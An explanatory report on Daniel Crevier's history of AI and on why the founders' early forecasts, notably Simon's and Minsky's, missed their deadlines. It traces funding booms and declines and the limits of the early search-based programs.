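# Daniel Crevier on the failed early predictions of Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and other AI pioneers

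## Who is Daniel Crevier, and what is his 1993 history of AI?

Daniel Crevier is a Canadian engineer whose book *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) records a number of failed early predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to explain why such able people were so wrong. In the years after 1956, when the field was new, several of its founders forecast that machines would match human beings at intellectual work within a few decades or sooner. The best-known of these forecasts came from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

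In this report, human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Some writers call this "human-level machine intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". A timeline forecast is a prediction that gives a date, or a number of years, for some achievement in AI.

Crevier, born in 1947, received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974, about when the early enthusiasm for AI was fading. In 1979 he founded Coreco, a company in image processing, which uses computers to extract information from pictures. When the book came out, he was also teaching at the University of Quebec's engineering school. He was a practitioner, a generation younger than the field's founders, and had lived through the later excitement about expert systems, programs that reproduce a human specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Muehlhauser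 (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Crevier's memory of reading about these systems in the early 1980s. Broad artificial intelligence might still be many years off, he recalled, but expert systems "suddenly seemed on the horizon or, at most, just over it".

Basic Books published the 386-page book for general readers. According to the publisher's description, Crevier interviewed the major figures at length, including Minsky, Simon, Simon's collaborator Allen Newell, and two prominent researchers of the next generation, Raj Reddy and Patrick Winston. He follows AI from its roots in philosophy, mathematics, psychology and neurology to the projects of his own day. The description lists expert systems, robotics and world-class chess among AI's successes, and language and learning among its shortcomings. It also mentions anecdotes about the founders'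 feuds, and the book includes a good deal of business history.

Crevier discusses the failed predictions at several points in the book. In the preface he writes that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s worked only on "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". On page 96 he discusses a startling forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, which Minsky denied making. On pages 115 and 117, the roboticist Hans Moravec talks about what researchers had promised their military sponsors. Garvey (2018) relies on these pages in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a short history of American AI. On page 144 Crevier says that older researchers came to see in the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality", and on page 196 he writes that by the end of that decade the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Muehlhauser also refers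 readers to the fifth chapter for how researchers began to realize how hard the problem was.

### The Dartmouth workshop

The field is usually dated to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. John McCarthy, a young mathematician, coined the name "artificial intelligence" for the workshop and organised it with Minsky, Nathan Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They worked on the assumption that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

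The Dartmouth workshop was small. The publisher's description of Crevier's book mentions ten scientists, some barely out of their doctoral studies. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and companies paid their own people. One foundation officer was sceptical even of that. *Funding a Revolution* also argues that accounts centred on McCarthy's energy understate Shannon's importance, because the foundation would have taken less notice of McCarthy without Shannon's name.

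Four of the people there matter most for the predictions. McCarthy later founded the AI project at Stanford. Minsky, who had written his 1954 dissertation on neural nets as a model of the brain, became the leading figure at MIT. Simon came to computing from political science and the study of how organisations make decisions, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Newell was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California that did much of its work for the Air Force. Simon and Newell built up AI at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in 1975 they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The citation, printed with Newell and Simon's award lecture (1976), credits them with basic contributions to AI, the psychology of human thought, and list processing, a way of programming with symbols instead of numbers.

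The workshop produced less than McCarthy had hoped. Fifty years later, he said the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought," a remark Muehlhauser quotes from Nils Nilsson's history of the field.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon arrived at Dartmouth with a program to show, the Logic Theorist, which they had designed with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw to look for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. Simon had already announced it to a class in January 1956, saying that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. One of the students, Edward Feigenbaum, remembered that everybody looked blank. Moews and Shrager (2026), who rebuilt two early versions of the program from the published listings and ran them, tell this story in *Executable Archaeology*.

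The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The part that Newell and Simon used starts from five axioms about statements and the connectives between them. In the notation used here, p ⊃ q means "p implies q", p ∨ q means "p or q", and ~p means "not p". Theorem 2.01, the first in the series, is (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, which means that a statement that implies its own denial is false. One axiom is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p. Replacing p with ~p throughout gives (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p, or q", so the part in brackets is another way of writing p ⊃ ~p, and the theorem is proved.

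That method, substitution, solves the easy cases. When it failed, the program worked backwards from its goal. To prove a statement B, it could look for a known theorem of the form A ⊃ B and then try to prove A, a step logicians call detachment. To prove A ⊃ C, it could find a known theorem A ⊃ B and then try to prove B ⊃ C, which is called chaining. Either way, it could then apply the same methods to the new and possibly easier problem.

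Each problem may lead to several new ones, and each of those to several more. If every step opens ten possibilities, six steps open a million. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine as problems get larger is called the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), the RAND report that introduced the Logic Theorist, distinguishes the program from the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing because it relied on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides the search for a solution but does not guarantee one. One such rule is to look only at theorems whose form fits the goal. A cruder one is to give up after a set amount of effort, and the 1956 version opened no new subproblems once it had made more than fifty attempts at substitution. As a result, the program misses some proofs. Its designers conceded that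 it could not prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, a simple truth of logic.

The program still performed well. Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957 that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For a later theorem, 2.85, it found a shorter proof than the one in *Principia*, and when Simon showed this to Russell, he "responded with delight". A working paper of January 1958 on the new proof lists "L. T." as its first author, ahead of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

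The figure of 38 needs some qualification, though. The program took the theorems in order, and for each one it could use all the earlier ones, even those it had failed to prove. It was also not yet fully running on a computer at the time of the workshop. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students had acted out the first version by hand, each playing a component of the program, and the first proof by computer came only in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC. Moews and Shrager have now put the hand-simulated version on a computer, probably for the first time. After Moews repaired some faults, including one that caused an endless loop, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The published program could report that it had found a proof but could not print it. None of this undermines the original claim, and the rerun, if anything, supports it.

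The Logic Theorist's quick success evidently raised its creators' expectations. They had settled on logic some time after October 1955 and had machine proofs ten months later, in a subject that educated people regarded as the height of pure reasoning. By late 1957 Simon was giving ten-year forecasts for chess and mathematics. But choosing logic had helped them. Newell had begun with chess, and the group then considered geometry. Moews and Shrager report that the group moved to logic to avoid simulating diagrams and visual perception. The Logic Theorist therefore worked on what this report calls a simplified problem, a small, tidy task that leaves out most of the difficulty of the real world. Researchers also speak of toy problems or microworlds, and the standard example is a program that stacks blocks on a table.

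### Two booms and two declines

The Cold War brought larger sums of money. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the next year the American defence department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, later renamed DARPA. Garvey describes it as the main funder of AI through both booms that followed. The first lasted from the late 1950s through much of the 1960s and centred on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford.

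Muehlhauser compares several accounts of how it ended, which give different dates. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, start the "dose of reality" in 1966, when an official committee found no prospect of general machine translation of scientific texts and the American government cancelled its translation projects. Others stress 1973, around the time DARPA was cutting its AI budget and James Lighthill's critical report led the British government to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities. Moravec, in a passage Garvey quotes from page 117 of Crevier, says contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank "to almost nothing". Nilsson, however, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Both views can be right if the cuts fell on basic research and the new money went to products.

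Those products were expert systems. One called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers. Feigenbaum, by now the leading advocate of expert systems, toured American computer science departments to warn of the threat. The United States, Britain and the European Community responded with large programmes. The American one, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, was to cost a billion dollars over a decade. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

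Veterans had seen something like it before. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". The phrase came to mean a period of low confidence and reduced funding after disappointed hopes, and people now apply it to the 1970s as well. The winter McDermott warned of came at the end of the 1980s, when expert systems failed to perform as their sellers had promised. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a sociological history of the field, gives a deeper reason why funders withdrew. Since the 1950s they had treated AI as a basic science that would progress if left to explore and judge itself, and in the 1980s they lost patience with the results.

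Crevier's book came out in the spring of 1993, in the middle of this second decline. Readers at the time could look back on two rounds of disappointment and saw no recovery in sight. Garvey places the low point three years later, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue four games to two.

### What reviewers and later historians made of it

The book was widely reviewed. Igor Aleksander reviewed it in *Nature* under the title "Ambitious intentions", and William Sims Bainbridge in *Science* under "Grand Hopes". The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer was cooler, noting Crevier's forecast that computers would acquire common sense by about 2020 and suggesting that he made the prospect of a greater intelligence seem less unsettling than it was. The reviewer thought the book would appeal mostly to followers of the AI movement, "like a sermon preached to believers". Another trade reviewer,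 whose review the bookseller Fishpond reprints, questioned the word "tumultuous" in the subtitle, finding the history closer to disappointing because AI had often failed to deliver the great things it promised.

Garvey has a related complaint, that insiders have written most of the histories of AI, usually from a narrowly American point of view. Crevier is one of his four examples, though the second charge fits him a little less well because he is Canadian, even if most of his interviewees worked in the United States. Yet the most damaging testimony in Garvey's own essay, Moravec's account of researchers exaggerating to keep their grants, comes from Crevier. Crevier was also fair to at least one opponent of the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI in a 1965 report for RAND and whom many researchers dismissed as ignorant. Muehlhauser got much the same impression of Dreyfus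 from Pamela McCorduck's earlier history, whereas Crevier's suggested that Dreyfus had been right on many counts. After reading the report, Muehlhauser agreed with Crevier. This is only one case, but if Crevier's belief in AI biased his history, the bias should show in his treatment of a critic like Dreyfus.

The interviews are a more serious worry, because Crevier's witnesses were often the people who had made the forecasts, or their colleagues and students, recalling, twenty or thirty years later, a record that had become embarrassing. Muehlhauser raises the same doubt about a later interview in which Minsky recalled his 1970 expectations, since nobody can tell how accurate his memory was. Muehlhauser also often found that secondary sources on the early forecasts disagreed with the originals, so each forecast's wording and context are worth checking in the talk or article where it first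 appeared.

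## What did Simon and Minsky predict, and what happened?

Simon, Newell and Minsky made their best-known forecasts between 1957 and 1967, and *Life* attributed one more to Minsky in 1970. None of these forecasts that had a firm deadline came true in time.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
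| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a stricter one |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Partly true from the late 1970s |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met |
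| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | None fixed | Not met by his death in 2016 |
| 1964 | Minsky | A machine may hold a reasonable conversation | 1974 | Early 2020s |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1992 to 1997 | Not met |
| 1970 | Attributed to Minsky, who denied it | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Not met |

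### The four predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The society's journal printed the talk early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with a note that the content was joint work, so the forecasts are Newell's as much as Simon's.

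The talk was about what operations research could not yet do. Its methods suited well-structured problems, which one can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Executives mostly face ill-structured ones. Drafting a sick-leave policy means finding the right words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon told his audience that computers could now start on these problems too, by using heuristics. He warned that successful examples were "still very few" and gave a short list. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, another program designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played decent checkers. A computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, which "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage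 at length.

Simon based four predictions for the next ten years on these beginnings and the speed of the research. He predicted that a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The wording of this fourth prediction comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. The extract in Conversable Economist ends at "qualitative statements", and almost any theory in psychology could satisfy that shortened version.

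None of the four predictions is a forecast of human-level AI. Simon came closer to one in the next paragraph, where he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He added that "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks that, read alongside the ten-year predictions, the remark sounds as if Simon expected highly general machines within a few decades.

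The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND, as Newell did, objected within months. His letter to the journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), jokingly advises forecasters to follow the "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." One working machine is enough to refute a prediction that it could never exist, but people who predict that it will exist can always ask for more time unless they set a deadline, as Simon and Newell had done by naming ten years. More seriously, Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those terms.

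Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) sums up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answers them in turn. They conceded nothing about the language. They wrote that they had left the words undefined because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". That made the claim clear, but much stronger than a handful of programs could support.

In October 1964, with three years to go, Simon still thought the forecast was justified and was sticking to it, according to Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* In the same article, Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program regularly beat him, observes that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice.

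Samuel's assessment held up. In 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, Mac Hack VI, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, became the first program to win a game in a human tournament. Its opponent was rated 1510, about average for an American tournament player. The next year David Levy, an international master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and Deep Blue defeated Kasparov over six games in 1997, about forty years after Simon made his ten-year forecast.

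Deep Blue won a match, not the title, but Simon's proviso about the rules covers that. Its method is a bigger problem for him, because he had based the forecast on programs that searched selectively, as people do. Deep Blue was a specialised machine that won by "brute force", in the words of Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*. So the event he predicted happened, but it lends little support to his reasons for expecting it.

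When the prediction about the theorem came true depends on what counts as success. The Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85 does not count, because the theorem was old and the proof came before the forecast. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but they planned the proof themselves. A better candidate is the proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found in 1996. If finding the proof is enough, this was the first success, 39 years after the talk. One could object that the program did not discover the theorem, because a mathematician had posed the question, and that few people outside the subject would call it important.

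By late 2026 AI had proved major open results, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. That answers the objection about importance, though this conjecture also came from a mathematician. If only a result that important counts, the theorem Simon and Newell predicted within ten years of their talk took 69.

The other two predictions are harder to judge. Simon did not say which critics had to like the music, or how many. From the 1980s David Cope's programs wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own, but whether that amounts to critical acceptance is a matter of taste. For psychology, there is some evidence of how quickly the field changed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which seemed likely to adopt the new approach early because one of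 its founders favoured it. In 1965–66 its computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, of which 56 went on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre had carried out no simulations of thinking. Even at Carnegie, Simon recalled, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared. The idea of the mind as a computer spread widely only when personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s. By then many psychologists were describing thought as information processing, which fits the loose second half of the prediction better than the first.

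These criteria are so loose that people have reached very different conclusions about how many of the predictions came true. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois mentions a 1994 interview in which Simon held that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. In 2019, Acquisition Talk credited him only with the chess prediction.

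Simon never took back his predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon gave the reference, advised Rapaport to read the whole article, and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, and wrote, "Some people never seem to learn." He may have meant that the direction was right, as it was on chess and theorems, but he had predicted these results "within ten years", and the timing was wrong.

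### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made a bolder prediction in his most quoted sentence, which said that within twenty years machines would have the capacity to do "any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from his *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), so the deadline was 1980. Writers often date it to 1965 and put the deadline at 1985, probably because many people cite *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, a 1965 volume in which Simon reprinted his earlier essays. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, for example, gives 1965 for another of his arguments about automation.

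The famous sentence appears within that argument. Comparative advantage is the economist's principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. Simon illustrated it with numbers in another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois quotes at length. Suppose a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time saves a hundred hours of human work if spent on dictation and a thousand if spent on arithmetic. As long as computer time is scarce, the computer should do the arithmetic and people should take the dictation. Simon expected firms to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

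He applied the same reasoning to the labour force of 1980. He predicted that people would keep their greatest relative advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI, since he thought people would keep an advantage over machines in many areas. This is a fair warning against a common reading that Simon predicted people would have no work left. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the companion essay as an explanation of why computers would not cause mass unemployment, and calls it "remarkably prescient".

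But Muehlhauser's reading is hard to defend as an account of what Simon thought machines would be able to do. People can have an advantage in the economist's sense and still be worse at every task, as the stenographers were. Simon also separated the two questions explicitly, writing that "technologically" machines would be capable of any work, while "economically" people would still do some of it. He was even clearer in the companion essay, where he wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to match the brain first, and thought it would be surprising if they did not equal its powers of problem solving and information handling "within the next decade", that is, by about 1970.

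Two details support Muehlhauser's view. Simon was writing about work in organisations, which is narrower than everything people do with their minds, and he thought machines were "much further" from replacing eyes, hands and legs. But the claim is still not modest, because a machine able to do every job in a firm would need a body and would come very close to human-level AI as this report uses the term.

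Nothing of the kind existed in 1980, or in 1985. Langlois remarks that people don't remember the seventies for computers that duplicated human cognitive skills. He still thinks the economic half of Simon's essay has held up remarkably well, because machines did take over well-defined tasks while people moved towards tasks that needed judgement and flexibility.

### Minsky: a lifetime, then a generation

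Minsky's early statements were more guarded. In 1961, aged 33, he said he was "very optimistic" about machines that solve intellectual problems and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but that does not strictly refute him, because he had said "may" and some of his younger contemporaries are still alive.

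In a panel exchange that year, which Muehlhauser reproduces, Minsky went further. He said it seemed possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man "in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky was also ready to bet that the 704, with the right program, could read print faster than a human. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and had told the audience he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..."

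Burck reported in the 1964 *Fortune* article that Minsky had predicted computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years. Minsky told the magazine that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". He said it might take five years if researchers worked hard, and might never happen if they loafed. These conditions make the forecast hard to fault, but ten years was far too short. Programs that could converse sensibly on almost any subject reached the public in the early 2020s, nearly sixty years later.

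Minsky made his firmest prediction in his 1967 textbook, *Computation*. He wrote, "Within a generation, I am convinced, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the ...", and said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He did not hedge this prediction, and it plainly covered the whole range of the intellect. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Crevier's history came out at the start of that period, when most of the intellect was still well beyond machines.

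### The *Life* article

The most extreme forecast is also the least certain. On 20 November 1970 *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a long article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach writes that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that have "incalculable" powers. Darrach says he checked this with others in the field, and that many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful" and wanted to allow fifteen years, but all agreed that there would be such a machine.

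Minsky protested at once. According to Crevier (p. 96), he "vehemently denied" having made the statement and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, in her history of AI, also reports that he wrote a long rebuttal, and says the researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies". Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told her that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that his own quotation was "made up".

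The article gives plenty of reason to believe them. Darrach misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He claims that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, laying plank bridges over crevices, but Crevier comments that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors!" The most serious problem is the opening scene, in which Darrach follows Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watches it push a ramp to a platform, roll up the ramp and nudge a block off the platform. Raphael said that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented an eyewitness account, and he could also have invented a quotation.

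The article itself contains some evidence that the forecast did not reflect Minsky's considered view. Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. Researchers struggling with that are unlikely to have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978. The forecast's timescale also fits badly with the "generation" Minsky had predicted three years earlier.

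On the other hand, Minsky did talk to *Fortune* in 1964 about what might happen in five or ten years, always with conditions. He may have said something similar to Darrach, who then left out the conditions. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled having sided with McCarthy, who used to say that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser searched for earlier versions of this remark and found McCarthy saying something like it in 1977 and Minsky quoting him in 1981, but nothing from around 1970, so Minsky's recollection does not settle the matter either.

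*Life* printed the forecast, Minsky disowned it, and the article is unreliable on matters that anyone can check. What Minsky said to Darrach is unknown, so anyone who quotes the forecast of three to eight years as his should mention the denial. His letter might help, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy and asks whether anyone still has one.

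## How does Crevier explain the overoptimism?

Crevier gives two main explanations. The first is that early AI methods worked on simplified problems but failed on realistic ones. The second comes from Hans Moravec, who told Crevier that researchers had exaggerated to keep their grants. The first explanation accounts for the founders' forecasts much better than the second.

### From simplified problems to real ones

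In his preface, which Muehlhauser quotes, Crevier grants that the early experiments "were fun to watch". Their methods failed on bigger problems largely because of the combinatorial explosion, which chess illustrates. A player usually has about 35 legal moves. Looking two turns ahead, one by each side, means considering 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play. Four turns make about 1.5 million, and eight make about 2.25 trillion. The Computer History Museum allows up to 38 moves a turn and 84 turns in a typical game, which gives 38⁸⁴ possible games, a number with 133 digits. A computer a thousand times faster can look only just under two turns further ahead in the same time.

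The founders knew about the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon had built the Logic Theorist around heuristics because they could not search everything, but they overestimated how far heuristics would take them. A chess program that could reliably pick out the five moves worth considering at each turn would have 390,625 lines to examine at eight turns instead of 2.25 trillion. In a small problem, a programmer can often supply good rules for choosing those moves. Chess is small in the sense that its rules fix every legal move, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no fixed list of possible actions.

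A program that solved only a small problem could still look very convincing. For his 1971 thesis at MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about an imaginary table covered with coloured blocks. It could say whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing it stood on, and answer questions about its own actions. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the historian Thomas Haigh explains that MIT researchers chose microworlds like this one because a general-purpose program would have run out of time and memory while searching through possible sequences of actions. Restricting the world made the search manageable, but it also removed the main difficulty of dealing with the real world. Winograd later said that he had scripted the famous dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even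 with blocks. By 1982 *Fortune* was using the term "first-step fallacy" for treating such a success as the start of a practical intelligent machine.

In the 1970s, mathematicians gave researchers another reason to expect slow progress, one that Simon could not have known in 1957. They identified a large class of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in computing time in the hardest cases. According to Haigh's earlier article, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), AI researchers found such problems, or worse ones, nearly everywhere they looked.

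The programs also lacked common sense, which the publisher's description of Crevier's book calls "the next necessary breakthrough". Researchers found that a program needed a great deal of background knowledge even to identify the nouns and verbs in a sentence. Elaine Rich wrote in a 1983 textbook, quoted by Haigh, that one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years was that "intelligence requires knowledge". This helps to explain why heuristics did not carry over. Without such knowledge, a program has no good way to decide what to ignore, whereas a cook knows enough about kitchens to ignore nearly everything one could physically do in one.

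### The pressure for money

Moravec told Crevier (p. 115), in a passage that Garvey quotes, that researchers' first proposals to ARPA had been much too optimistic and that the results fell well short. But the researchers felt they could not "promise less than in the first one, so they promised more". Moravec called this "a web of increasing exaggeration". He said (p. 117) that ARPA officials eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut their contracts.

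Moravec's account is one participant's memory, but Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said much the same. In 1982 he told *Fortune* that when money was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", a remark Muehlhauser reprints. This supports Moravec, though the wording is so similar that both men may have been repeating something people in the field often said.

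ARPA's known funding methods fit this story less well. According to Haigh, the agency supported well-connected groups in the 1960s without holding formal competitions or requiring specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, gave it a great deal of ARPA money, and later returned to run the project ARPA was funding there. Researchers funded on such terms had little need to raise their promises each time. Pressure to promise more makes more sense in the early 1970s, when, as Moravec remembered it, things were getting "a little bit weird". By then Simon and Minsky had already published their best-known forecasts.

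The cuts had another cause. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. A laboratory could therefore lose its grant even if it had kept every promise.

Haigh also argues that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories while the field kept growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The people most likely to write memoirs and give speeches came from the laboratories that lost money. Crevier's publisher names five interviewees, all of whom worked at MIT or Carnegie Mellon, so Crevier probably heard more about the cuts than he would have elsewhere.

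Garvey extends the financial explanation to the forecasts themselves. He treats Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions as promises, and says they induced the new agency, ARPA, to notice AI and fund it generously. Their reply to Bellman gives some evidence that they wanted an audience, since they wrote that they hoped to get leading thinkers to pay attention to developments they judged "only a decade off". But ARPA did not exist when Simon gave his talk, and Haigh says that Carnegie did not at first rank with MIT and Stanford. It had won substantial ARPA money only by the 1970s. Simon was also still defending the predictions in 1998, when no grant can have depended on them.

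People with no AI laboratory to finance could be just as optimistic. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 there would be a machine able to learn like a baby, surpass Newton and design its own successor. Researchers probably exaggerated in their proposals of the early 1970s because they needed money, but the earlier forecasters seem to have been sincere.

### Chess and the human mind

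If the founders believed what they said, they must have thought they could learn something about intelligence in general from success at logic or chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck try to explain why in their 1983 book on Japan's Fifth Generation project. They write that the early researchers thought anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", because they supposed that the same few principles lay behind all intelligent activity and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out, with hindsight, that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play chess badly.

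Feigenbaum had been Simon's student and knew these people well. He also had a reason to call their approach mistaken, because he was promoting expert systems, which relied on specialist knowledge instead of general principles. But there is other evidence that researchers thought of chess in this way. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, notes that since the mid-1960s they have compared chess to the geneticists' fruit fly, a simple and familiar subject used to learn about more complex ones. The comparison works only if chess has enough in common with the rest of thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, which suggests that chess doesn't, at least for a machine that plays by searching.

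HP Newquist, in a 1994 history that Muehlhauser quotes, suggests that the early researchers held a different mistaken belief. They did not know how people think, and so could not say how to make a machine do the same, but most expected to clear up this "minor problem" within a few years. Simon's 1957 prediction about psychology supports Newquist, since anyone who expected programs to explain the mind within ten years could reasonably expect machines to match human thought soon afterwards.

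Both accounts are compatible with Crevier's, because he explains why the programs failed to improve as expected, while these historians explain why the founders had expected so much of them.

### Could anyone have seen the mistake at the time?

Several people doubted the founders' timetable. The most thorough was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described how early successes in the field had led to grand claims, and how unexpected difficulties had then led to disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade too. Dreyfus argued that people understand ambiguous sentences by knowing the context and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, and that programs following explicit rules had nothing equivalent.

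Crevier concludes that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments" (p. 125). He adds that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. That may be too kind to the researchers, who were aggressive too. Seymour Papert arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and the program Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost, to the delight of his opponents. He protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers seldom answered Dreyfus's report, and often misrepresented it when they did.

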